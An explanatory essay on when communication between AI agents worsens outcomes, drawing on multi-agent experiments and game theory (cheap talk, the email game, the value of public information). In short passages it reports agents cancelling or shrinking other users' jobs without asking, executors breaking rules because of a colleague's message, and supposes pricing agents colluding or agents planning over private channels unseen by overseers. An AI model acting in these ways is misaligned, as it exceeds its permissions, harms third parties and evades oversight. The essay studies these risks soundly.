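# When more communication between AI agents makes outcomes worse

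## What counts as more communication, and worse for whom

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that send each other messages. An agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal. Most current agents are language models (programs that generate text) with tools and a way to send messages. Developers let agents communicate so that they can divide work, share what they find and avoid interfering with each other. But messages can also spread one agent's mistake to all the others, or let a few agents agree on something whose consequences fall on other people. Whether more communication makes things better or worse therefore depends on the kind of communication and on whose outcomes count.

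*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the Dining Philosophers, an old puzzle from computer science. Five agents sit round a table with five forks, one between each pair of neighbours. An agent eats when it holds both forks beside it. At each step, all five agents move at once, and each can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five grab the left fork, each agent has one fork, nobody can eat, and the table is in deadlock.

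With no messages, five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, deadlocked in 90% of 30 episodes, while agents that picked their moves at random deadlocked in only 13%. The copies deadlocked so often because copies of one model with the same view of the table tend to make the same move. One round of messages before each move only lowered the deadlock rate to 87%. With three rounds, none of 20 episodes deadlocked. With five rounds, one of 20 did, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with so few episodes.

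### Channels, games and equilibria

A channel is any means by which one agent's output can reach another, such as a direct message or a shared file. Because shared files count, experimenters can leave a channel open without intending to. In a clinic-booking test in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents without a messaging tool could still pass facts through shared patient notes.

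Game theory describes an interaction between agents as a game, which specifies the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how well the result serves that player's goal. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose two agents need the same server. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both go, or both wait, both get 0. Without randomised play, there are two equilibria, one for each order, and two identical agents that cannot communicate have no way to choose between them. The message "I'll go first" solves the problem without changing the payoffs. Economists call such a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. What it can achieve depends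 on how closely the agents' interests align.

Agents' interests often agree only in part. In GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely, but any one of them would catch more this month by taking 11. After each catch the agents can talk. Removing that discussion raised overuse by 22% among the four models that had sustained the stock in more than a tenth of runs. Those models are old now, but the game is still used. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reuses it without the discussion period, but its agents can still react to each other because each sees what every other agent took in earlier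 rounds.

### Four ways to communicate more

"More communication" can mean more messages or rounds, more links between agents, richer messages, or more privacy.

In the fork experiment, which varied the number of rounds, one round had almost no effect and three had the full effect. When every agent can write to every other, the number of links grows faster than the team. Five agents then have ten links, compared with four if one agent coordinates and the others write only to it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared coding teams that received their tasks in advance with teams that divided the tasks among themselves. The self-organising teams sent more messages, spent more rounds talking without finishing anything, and had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with preassigned tasks. They did cope better with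 slow members, because a fast agent could pick up unfinished work. The experiment changed who assigned the work, so it does not directly measure the effect of links. The extra messages may be as much a symptom of having more to settle as a cause of the worse results.

An agent can send a bare verdict, the reasons for it, or the raw evidence. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) studied five kinds of three-agent team. It labelled each part of their messages as an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to a colleague, or a statement that nothing had changed, then masked one category at a time. Masking the answers raised accuracy on mathematics by 17 percentage points in one team design. Masking the reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 points in a design where agents had assigned roles, but raised it by 18 points in a design where they had none. For one of the two models tested,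 masking random text of equal length changed scores by little more than a point at most, so message length alone does not explain these changes. The results are hard to reduce to a rule more specific than the finding in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) that longer messages gave the receiver useful context on some tasks and only overhead on others.

Privacy concerns who else can read a message. The agents at the table send every message to everyone. A private channel would let two of them agree on a plan that the other three and the people in charge never see, which no number of broadcasts would allow.

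These four quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose three agents must decide whether a company should pay an invoice. Agent A has found a bank record showing that the company already paid it last month. Agent B has checked the supplier's address and agent C the arithmetic, and both are correct. If every agent sends only its verdict to the other two for three rounds, they send 18 messages, and the vote stays at two to one for paying, or worsens to three to none if A gives way. If A instead sends the bank record once to each colleague, two messages settle the matter. If A sends it privately to B alone, one message changes the vote to the right answer, but C and the company's auditor can't see why it changed. The arrangement that fails therefore uses far more messages than the two that reach the right answer.

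### Worse for whom

The simplest standard is the agents' own payoffs, meaning the score in a game or the reward in training. A second is whether the people the agents serve get what they asked for. The last is what happens to third parties, who take no part in the exchange but are affected by the agents' actions.

An exchange between agents can raise their payoffs while harming third parties. Imagine two pricing agents working for rival shops. The product costs each shop 6. The shops compete at a price of 7 and split 100 buyers, so each earns 50. Then one agent offers to hold its price at 10 if the other does the same, the other agrees, and both keep to it. Twenty buyers drop out, the shops split the remaining 80, and each earns 160. The agents' payoffs have more than tripled. The shop owners also benefit, provided that they wanted only profit and are not prosecuted. The remaining buyers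 pay 240 more in total, which exceeds the shops' combined gain of 220 even before counting the loss to the 20 who no longer buy. If an experiment recorded only the sellers' profits, communication would appear to have improved the outcome.

Agents can also earn higher payoffs while acting against the wishes of the people they serve. Paliskara and colleagues saw some agents cancel or shrink other users' jobs without asking, and the episodes where this happened usually had higher group scores.

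Most experiments leave out third parties. GovSim is more careful than most, with separate measures for total gain, equality between agents, and survival of the resource, but it leaves them out too. In one of its scenarios, five factories share a river instead of a lake. Each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water, and the clean part doubles every month. As with the fish, the factories score highest if they agree to use up half the resource every month, which here means polluting half the river. That may well be better than what they would do without talking, which is often to ruin the river at once. But the simulation includes nobody who lives downstream, and its scores wouldn't count the harm to them if it did.

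### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers can measure the effect of communication by running the same agents with and without a communication channel, keeping their instructions, tools and budget the same. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, because tokens are the common measure of how much computation a model has used.

Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, comes closest to this ideal. In the larger of the two team set-ups, two specialists and a coordinator produce a recommendation for a fourth agent, the executor, which alone can act. Zhu runs the first three agents once and freezes their output. The executor then faces the identical task three times: with the real message, with no message, and with a placebo, a neutral text in the same format. It picks one of three scripts (check the prerequisite and then act, act directly,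 or do nothing). A program replays that choice in one world where the prerequisite holds and another where it does not, and checks whether the action completed the task and whether it broke the rules. For *n* matched runs the effect of the message is

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*<sub>real</sub> − *Y*<sub>placebo</sub>),

where *Y* is 1 if the executor broke the rule in that run and 0 if it did not.

Across 960 matched runs with four models, executors broke the rule 21.4% of the time with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. The message's content therefore added 16.4 points, and the presence of any text added about four. The real messages also raised the share of tasks completed where acting was allowed, so an evaluator who looked only at completed work would have concluded that the channel helped.

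In another set of tasks, the executor needed information that only its colleagues could supply, and the message raised safe completion by 74 points over silence and lowered violations by 10. Zhu designed the two sets to have these opposite dependencies, and the second contains only 12 task pairs, so we can't infer from the results how often communication helps or hurts in deployed systems. We can conclude that the same channel can do either. Much depended on whether the coordinator's message recommended a check or told the executor to go ahead.

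Comparisons less careful than this one tend to change something else along with communication, most often the number of agents, the amount of computation or the length of the text the receiver reads.

The number of agents alone can change the result. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari went from five agents to ten, without letting them exchange messages, deadlock fell from 90% to 10%. Someone who added five agents and a communication channel at the same time might have attributed the drop to the channel.

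Computation is the confound with the longest record. Agents that exchange messages also think more, since each message prompts another pass over the problem. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of reasoning tokens equal on questions that require several linked facts. At 500 tokens a single agent averaged 39.0% correct, a team passing work down a line 37.6% and a debating pair 38.0%. (At 100 tokens the teams were ahead, but at that budget, they note, the models hardly reason at all.) They also give a theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team makes out of *C*. Then

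I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one quantity tells about the other. A summary cannot contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. The guarantee assumes that the single agent makes full use of *C*, which models often fail to do when *C* is long. Nor does it help where the facts start out in different hands and no agent has *C* to begin with.

To equalise computation between groups, the experimenter has to fix the token allowance beforehand. Zhu points out that matching the tokens each group turned out to use is a mistake, because the messages themselves affect that number. The size of the allowance also matters, and a test at only one size can miss this. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) tested two games where communication was already known to help. With the same total number of actions, five communicating agents finished one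 of the games in 65% of trials, while five independent agents were stuck by the fourth level. When each agent had a fifth as many actions, the communicating team did worse than a single agent with the same total as the team.

A message also lengthens the receiver's prompt, which has effects regardless of what the message says. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports that adding a sentence of any content shifted the results of coding agents. To control for this, *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) replaces the peers' views with irrelevant encyclopaedia text as a placebo. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) has the receiver revise its answer with no message at all, which separates the benefit of reconsidering the answer from the benefit of another agent's message.

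Comparing a team with a single agent therefore cannot isolate the effect of communication, even when their budgets match. The team also differs in how roles and facts are divided, and sometimes in what its members may do. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent all the facts of a puzzle and gave two copies of that agent half each. They let the lone agent revise its answer to offset the pair's extra turns. The pairs nearly always did worse, and the weakest models succeeded about half as often as they did alone. This shows how much worse agents do when the information is split between them and they have to recombine it by talking. It isn't evidence against communication, because neither half of the facts was enough to solve the puzzle. A pair without a channel would have done even worse.

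The fork experiment passes most of these tests, since the agents, the table and the instructions stayed the same while the rounds of messages varied. But it didn't hold computation constant, because three rounds took four to five times as many model calls. Giving the agents a longer memory of past moves, without messages, changed nothing, which counts against longer context as the explanation. Extra reasoning is harder to rule out, because deadlock fell to 5% when Hasan and BusiReddyGari merely told the agents to reason about what their neighbours would do, without letting them exchange messages. To separate the effect of communication from that of extra reasoning, the agents would have to write three rounds of messages that nobody delivers.

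## Cheap talk: when free messages inform, mislead or change nothing

A free, non-binding message is worth believing only if the sender has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who can give her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she always claims high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

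### How much a biased sender can convey

Most pairs of agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a sender can convey when its interests partly match the receiver's. The sender knows a number *t*, the state of the world, and sends a message about it. The receiver knows only how likely each state is, and chooses an action *a* after reading the message. In the simplest version *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are

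receiver: −(*a* − *t*)²

sender: −(*a* − *t* − *b*)².

The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it to exceed the state by *b*, the bias, and both know the value of *b*.

For example, an agent might ask a scheduler for computing capacity, where *t* is the share of the cluster that its job needs and *a* is the share that the scheduler grants. The scheduler wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while the agent wants five percentage points more, so *b* is 0.05. If the scheduler took requests at face value, an agent that needed 40% would ask for 45%. If the scheduler then learned to subtract five points, the agent would ask for 50%. This would continue without end, so the scheduler can't rely on the agent to report its exact need honestly.

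Vague requests can. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval contains *t*. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem itself stands.) Suppose the scheduler distinguishes only small, medium and large requests, and answers each with the average need of the agents that send it. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two grants, or agents near the boundary would switch to the other request. The sender's ideal grant there is the boundary plus *b*, so that point has to lie halfway between the two grants, and each grant is the midpoint of its own interval. It follows that every interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *ℓ*,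 their lengths add up to

*Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *ℓ* has to be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

With *b* at 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the scheduler grants about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An agent that needs 0.40 would like 0.45. A medium request gets it 0.30. Exaggerating with a large request would get it 0.73, which is further from what it wants, so it honestly asks for medium. With *b* at 0.25 or more, the expression is at least 1 for two messages, so nothing the agent sends carries information and the scheduler always grants half the cluster.

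None of this depends on how many words the sender has available. Three buttons would do as well as unlimited English at a bias of 0.05, and at 0.25 both are useless. A wider channel cannot carry more than the conflict of interest allows. (This limit is for a single message in one direction. A conversation can get somewhat further, but as long as *b* is above zero it can't bring out the exact state.)

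Losing information leaves the sender worse off too. Measured by the squared error in the payoffs, the scheduler's average loss is 0.083 if it learns nothing, 0.016 with three messages and zero if it knows *t*. The requesting agent's average loss is always the scheduler's plus *b*², which is 0.0025 here. The requesting agent would therefore commit to honesty before it knows what its job needs, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so. To get more information from such an exchange, designers have to bring the agents' interests closer together or make the claims checkable.

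### When a promise proves nothing

Agents also send messages about what they intend to do, and can change their minds afterwards. Farrell and Rabin look for two properties in such a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two agents need the same server and one says "I'll go first", the message is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because an agent that meant to wait would gain nothing by saying it.

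In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which a promise has only one of them. Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two hunters, and hunting rabbits, which each can catch alone. Each cell lists Artemis's payoff first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

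Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria. Stag is the risky choice, better for Artemis only if the chance that Calliope joins her is above seven in eight. Suppose Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Artemis does best to keep her word, so the promise is self-committing. But if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Since she would make the promise either way, Aumann concluded that it conveys nothing about what she will do, and that talk should leave the outcome unchanged.

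Farrell and Rabin found the argument forceful but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds in changing pairs, and in each round one member of the pair could mark a slip of paper to tell the other which action they intended to take. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, and got similar results from all three. He also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does.

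| Game and order of events | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before action | 79% | 2% |

With a single free message, the pairs went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, so Aumann's claim was wrong as a prediction about people. Feeling bound by what they had written does not fully explain the players' success. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders also promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them kept the promise, and their partners mostly ignored it.

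The order of events mattered more than theory predicts. When senders had to commit to an action before writing the message, cooperation fell by more than half. Some groups settled on hunting stag and others on hunting rabbits, and under the strictest statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. Charness suggests that the reversed order draws attention to the sender's motive for lying. Experiments on students don't establish that AI agents would react the same way, but if they do, a message from an agent that has already acted would deserve less trust than one from an agent still deciding.

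Letting both players speak does not reliably improve on letting one speak. Charness also reports an experiment by Clark and colleagues in a game of Aumann's type, where both players announced their intentions at once. They announced the risky action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without communication. When Charness ran the same payoffs with one speaker, the players took the risky action 90% of the time. But in a related game where a player who chose the safe action had nothing to gain from lying, Cooper and colleagues found that both players took the risky action in 53% of pairs with one speaker and 90% with two. The experiments also differed in their subjects and the form of the messages, so the number of speakers may not fully explain the different results.

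Aumann's argument also applies to a firm that invites its rival to restrict output, because the firm wants the rival to accept even if the firm itself plans to cheat. Farrell and Rabin doubt that this makes such invitations harmless, and experiments generally support the legal ban on talk that could sustain high prices.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Agents can ignore a new channel. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well send noise, and if the sender sends noise, the receiver is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Every equilibrium of the game without messages therefore remains an equilibrium when the agents can talk, and talk can add others. The theory identifies all of them but does not predict which one the agents will reach.

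Farrell and Rabin think that some outcomes in which listeners ignore messages can be dismissed. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They would not treat Sally's "my ability is high" as noise if she had no reason to lie. But relying on ordinary meaning can also hurt the receiver. Suppose Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and the company does not. If the company hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and the company gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and it loses 2. It can also hire her as a manager who picks the task herself, which gives each of them 3.

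If Sally must tick one of two boxes on a form, she ticks the right one, because she prefers the right task to the wrong one. If she can write freely, she does better by writing "I won't tell you before you hire me". The company can then expect only 1.5 from guessing, so it makes her a manager. Its payoff falls from 5 to 3, and the total falls from 7 to 6. There is still an equilibrium in which Sally discloses the task, but only if the company reads her refusal as a report about the tasks, which Farrell and Rabin find absurd. So a richer language can leave the receiver with less information than a form with two boxes.

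Talk also helps less when agents prefer different equilibria. In the earlier example of two agents that need one server, going first is worth 2, going second 1 and any other outcome nothing. If the agents cannot talk and have to randomise, each tries to go first with probability two-thirds in equilibrium and expects 0.67. If they can talk, each can name "odd" or "even" at random, with one agent going first if the words match and the other if they differ. Each then expects 1.5, and neither can change the odds by choosing its word differently. Farrell and Rabin describe this kind of scheme but doubt that real players would settle on it. They expect both players to announce "I'm going first", which leaves the conflict unresolved. With enough rounds of messages, one of them can always agree to go second and get 1. A similar conflict may explain why the agents at the fork table needed more than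 one round.

Some outcomes can't be reached with any public coin toss and require a mediator who advises each agent privately. Suppose two agents can each push or yield. If one pushes and the other yields, they get 7 and 2 respectively. If both yield, they get 6 each, and if both push, they get nothing. The mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both yield, only the first agent pushes, or only the second does. It tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to push knows that the other will yield, so it pushes. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to push or yield, so it yields, which gets it 4 on average, while pushing would get it 3.5. Both agents therefore follow the advice and get 5 on average, compared with 4.67 in the best equilibrium that treats them alike without a mediator. Economists call a scheme like this a correlated equilibrium,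 meaning that no agent gains by departing from its private advice.

A mediator can also make both agents worse off even when they follow its advice. Suppose it tells both to push one time in five, and otherwise tells one to push and the other to yield, with equal chances of either role. An agent told to push thinks the other will yield with probability two-thirds. Pushing and yielding then give it the same expected payoff, so it has no reason to disobey. An agent told to yield knows that the other will push, so it yields. Both follow the advice, and each has an expected payoff of 3.6. Their combined payoff is lower than in any equilibrium they could have reached without a mediator.

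### When some receivers believe what they read

So far every receiver has worked out what the sender would gain from a lie. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) explains that this reasoning leaves messages between pure opponents with no role. If a message contained useful information, the receiver would use it in a way that hurt the sender, so the sender would avoid sending it. In equilibrium, opponents therefore ignore each other's messages. Yet deception between enemies often works. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans concentrated their defences on Calais instead of Normandy.

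Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains this by dropping the assumption that everyone is fully rational. In a simplified case, an attacker strikes one of two servers and a defender can protect only one. Without messages, both choose at random, and defenders stop half of all attacks. If the attacker can announce a target first and 80% of defenders believe the announcement, the attacker names one server and strikes the other. The defenders who believe it stop no attacks, and the other 20%, who expect a lie, stop every attack. Overall, the share of attacks stopped falls from 50% to 20%. The typical defender is worse off than without messages, although any defender could have ignored them.

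The result changes if only 30% of defenders are credulous. The shrewd ones can then act on the announcement just often enough that half of all defenders act on it. Lying and telling the truth then work equally well for the attacker, and credulous defenders stop half the attacks, as they would have without the announcement. In Crawford's model, rational players exploit the credulous in some cases, and in others the rational players' behaviour protects everyone.

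An opponent can also exploit excessive suspicion. In an example Crawford takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, a general lights campfires on the road where his troops are waiting. His fleeing enemy assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and walks into the ambush.

In financial advice, the interests of advisers and investors can differ only in part. Crawford discusses an American regulator's complaint against an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch. According to the complaint, the analyst gave no internet stock either of the two lowest grades on a five-point scale between 1999 and 2001, and he kept a favourable public rating for one company while privately dismissing its stock. Investors who understood his motives could have discounted the ratings, but those who took "buy" literally would have been better off without them.

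Language-model agents can resemble the credulous investor. Some executors in Zhu's matched runs broke a rule because of a colleague's message, although nobody was trying to deceive them. (True information can also harm agents who are honest and who interpret it correctly, for reasons unrelated to credulity.)

### Confirmations without end

Two agents with the same interests have no reason to lie to each other, but they can still fail to coordinate if some messages don't arrive. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that extra confirmations may not help. Suppose two agents run the two halves of an online service. On 60% of nights, both should stay on the old version. On the other 40%, an upgrade is ready and both should switch. Each gets 10 if both make the right choice and 0 if both make the wrong one. An agent that switches alone loses 20, and its partner gets 0.

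Only agent 1 learns whether the upgrade is ready. If it is, agent 1's machine automatically notifies agent 2. Agent 2's machine confirms, agent 1's machine confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so when the upgrade is ready, about a hundred get through on average. Each agent then sees how many messages its own machine sent and decides whether to switch.

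In the only equilibrium where agent 1 stays put on ordinary nights, neither agent ever switches, however many messages got through. The proof starts with an agent 2 that has heard nothing. It stays, because the probability that there is no upgrade is 60%, while the probability that there is one and the notice went missing is only 0.4%. If agent 1 sent the notice and got no reply, either the notice or the reply went missing. The missing notice is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because a reply can only go missing if the notice arrived. Agent 2 stays if the notice went missing, so switching is worth at most about −5 to agent 1, and it stays too. An agent 2 that got the notice but no answer to its reply faces the same odds about agent 1, so it also stays. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

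The agents lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both agents know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. After any finite number of confirmations, one agent is still unsure whether the last one arrived, and in this game that doubt is enough to make all the confirmations useless.

Agents can coordinate better with fewer messages. If agent 1's machine sends one notice and agent 2's machine never replies, agent 1's expected payoff from switching is 9.7, provided that agent 2 switches whenever it gets the notice. Switching is also agent 2's best choice in that case. This is one of several equilibria, and in it the agents coordinate on 99% of upgrade nights. The problem comes from a chain of confirmations with no fixed end. A fixed number can work, because the agents can agree to switch once the final message has arrived.

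How far the result generalizes depends on how the information spreads. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic timing and to more than two players who never meet as one group, and suggests it may also hold when players choose whether to communicate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), by contrast, a mediator informs both players in the same way instead of telling one first. The players can then coordinate on the risky action again if messages fail rarely enough.

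Rubinstein himself presented the example as a paradox, and it's hard to believe that two agents would refuse to switch after fifty confirmations. The proof assumes that each agent reasons upwards from zero, one step for every message, and expects its partner to do the same. Agents that stop after a few steps have no reason to hold back at fifty, and once each expects the other to switch, switching is the right choice. The evidence on people and models also suggests that a few messages are usually enough to coordinate. One written promise was enough for most of Charness's pairs, and three rounds were enough at the fork table, but neither experiment used an unreliable channel, so neither tests Rubinstein's case directly. His argument still applies fully to agents that may each switch only when certain that the other will, since no number of confirmations over an unreliable channel will let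 them switch.

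## How shared information can harm honest agents

Free information cannot make a lone agent that reasons well worse off on average. Suppose the agent must decide whether to install a software update that has a 70% chance of working. A working update is worth 10, a faulty one is worth −20, and not installing it is worth 0. Installing it untested is worth 1 on average. If a free test is right 80% of the time, the agent can install only after a pass, which raises the average to 4.4. If the test were too weak to change the decision, the agent would install the update anyway and still average 1.

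In general, let *e* be the result of an observation and *U*(*a*) the payoff from act *a*. Then

E[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*U*(*a*) | *e*)] ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*)].

The agent picks the best act after seeing each possible result on the left side, and picks one act before seeing the result on the right. It could choose that same act after every result, so the left side can't be smaller. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits the proof to Savage (1954) and Good (1967), and extends it to uncertain evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

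The proof assumes that the observation costs nothing and that making it doesn't change anything that affects how well the agent's acts turn out. The result doesn't hold without such assumptions, and in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion clearly false as it stands. The second assumption often fails when other agents receive the same information, because they may change their prices, offers or votes in response, which affects the first agent's payoff. The first agent can ignore the information but can't stop the others from acting on it, so true information can leave every agent worse off.

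### News that comes before the deal

Suppose a random draw will give one of two agents an hour on a fast server and the other nothing. For each agent, *x* hours are worth √*x*, so the first minutes are worth more than the last. If they agree before the draw that the winner will give the loser half the hour, each gets a value of √0.5, or about 0.71. But if someone announces the winner before they agree, the winner has no reason to share. One agent then gets 1 and the other gets 0, so before the announcement each expects only 0.50.

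The announcement removed the uncertainty that had made both agents willing to share, and it gave neither of them anything useful to do. The loss is large enough that each agent would rather give up almost half of its guaranteed half-hour than let the announcement come first.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found the same effect in markets. People who dislike risk and have not yet traded would pay a well-informed outsider not to reveal what is going to happen, because an early announcement makes some people's holdings valuable and others' worthless before anyone can insure against the loss.

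Hirshleifer also showed that the value of information depends on how many people have it. In his main example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will harvest the same amount as everyone else next year, either 200 units (with probability 60%) or 80 (with probability 40%). If one person secretly learns which harvest is coming, trading on that knowledge raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they also speculate on how prices will move once the news gets out. This gain comes entirely at the expense of the others. If everyone learns the news at once, they all want to make the same trade, so nobody will take the other side. Prices change, but everyone keeps the corn they started with, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Public news does no harm in this example because people with identical holdings have nothing to insure each other against.

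The harm also disappears if people trade before the news arrives, which Hirshleifer thought was the more realistic case. Early news can also be valuable if it changes what people produce. Suppose the server's eventual winner could use advance notice to prepare its jobs and get more out of the hour. If the notice arrives before the agents agree to share, preparation has to make the hour as good as two hours just to bring each agent's expected payoff back to 0.71. If they agree to share before the notice arrives, the same preparation gives each of them 1. They do best to agree on how to divide the result before they find out who has won. The agreement has to be binding, because the winner would gain by breaking a promise that nothing enforced.

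### Public signals that carry too much weight

Public information can also harm agents that have nothing to insure. Suppose many agents each forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity. Each has a private estimate *x* of the true figure, and all see a public announcement *y*, both with random errors. An agent earns more if its forecast is close to the true figure, and also if it is close to the other agents' forecasts.

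Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a game of this kind. The weight on matching the others is *r*, and the weight on being right is 1 − *r*. Matching is purely a contest, in which one agent's gain is another's loss, so the agents' total payoff depends only on how close their forecasts are to the truth. Let α be the precision of the announcement and β the precision of each private reading, where precision means 1 divided by the variance of the error. An agent that cared only about being right would weight the two in proportion to their precision. In the game's only equilibrium, each agent instead forecasts

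*a* = (α*y* + β(1 − *r*)*x*) / (α + β(1 − *r*)).

The factor 1 − *r* shrinks the weight on the private reading. The announcement is the better guide to what the others will forecast, because they have all seen it, whereas nobody else has seen this agent's reading. Each agent also knows that the others are leaning towards the announcement for the same reason, which makes it lean further. The average squared error is then

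(α + β(1 − *r*)²) / (α + β(1 − *r*))².

With *r* at 0.75 and β at 1, the results are as follows.

| Precision of the announcement (α) | Weight its precision justifies | Weight the agents give it | Error with the justified weight | Error in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no announcement) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.68 |

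A poor announcement would help a little if agents weighted it according to its accuracy. Because they try to match each other's forecasts, they give it about three times that weight, and its error pulls all their forecasts in the same direction. No single agent can do better by weighting it correctly, because its forecast would then be further from the others.

Morris and Shin wrote with central banks in mind. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making markets too volatile. They also describe a slower form of damage, in which agents who make little use of their private readings have less reason to obtain good ones.

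Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but argued that it supports openness. A more precise announcement does harm only if

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

The right-hand side is positive only when agents care more about matching each other than about being right. Its maximum is 1/8, at *r* = 0.75. Improving the announcement can therefore do harm only if it is more than eight times as noisy as a single agent's private reading. Svensson considers that much noise extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private forecaster. An announcement as precise as the private readings always produces a better outcome than no announcement.

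Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that an announcement beats silence only if α exceeds β(2*r* − 1), a threshold that approaches the private precision β when agents care about little except matching. They also questioned the assumption that all the errors are independent. In their example, two agents' private readings share an error. A central bank has one source with the same error and another that is independent, and it can publish either its best estimate from both or the independent source alone. If the two sources are equally noisy, the combined estimate has half the variance of the independent source. Yet the agents' average error is 0.39 with the combined estimate and 0.35 with the independent source, because the combined estimate repeats an error the agents already have. Svensson preferred a version in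 which the flawed source contains less of the shared error, and in that version the combined estimate is the better one to publish. Which version applies is an empirical question. Agents that run on the same model or read the same documents plausibly share many errors, which would bring them closer to the example in the reply.

Later work both strengthened and limited the case against disclosure. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found the case considerably stronger when the central bank also acts on the economy directly. But agreement has no value to society in Morris and Shin's model, while agents that must use compatible file formats or avoid each other's servers do benefit from agreeing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions differ in models that count agreement as a benefit. In a wider class of games,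 Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found that a motive to match makes agents more sensitive to public information and increases the volatility of their combined behaviour. That is a drawback in forecasting, but close to what a team wants when its members need to act together.

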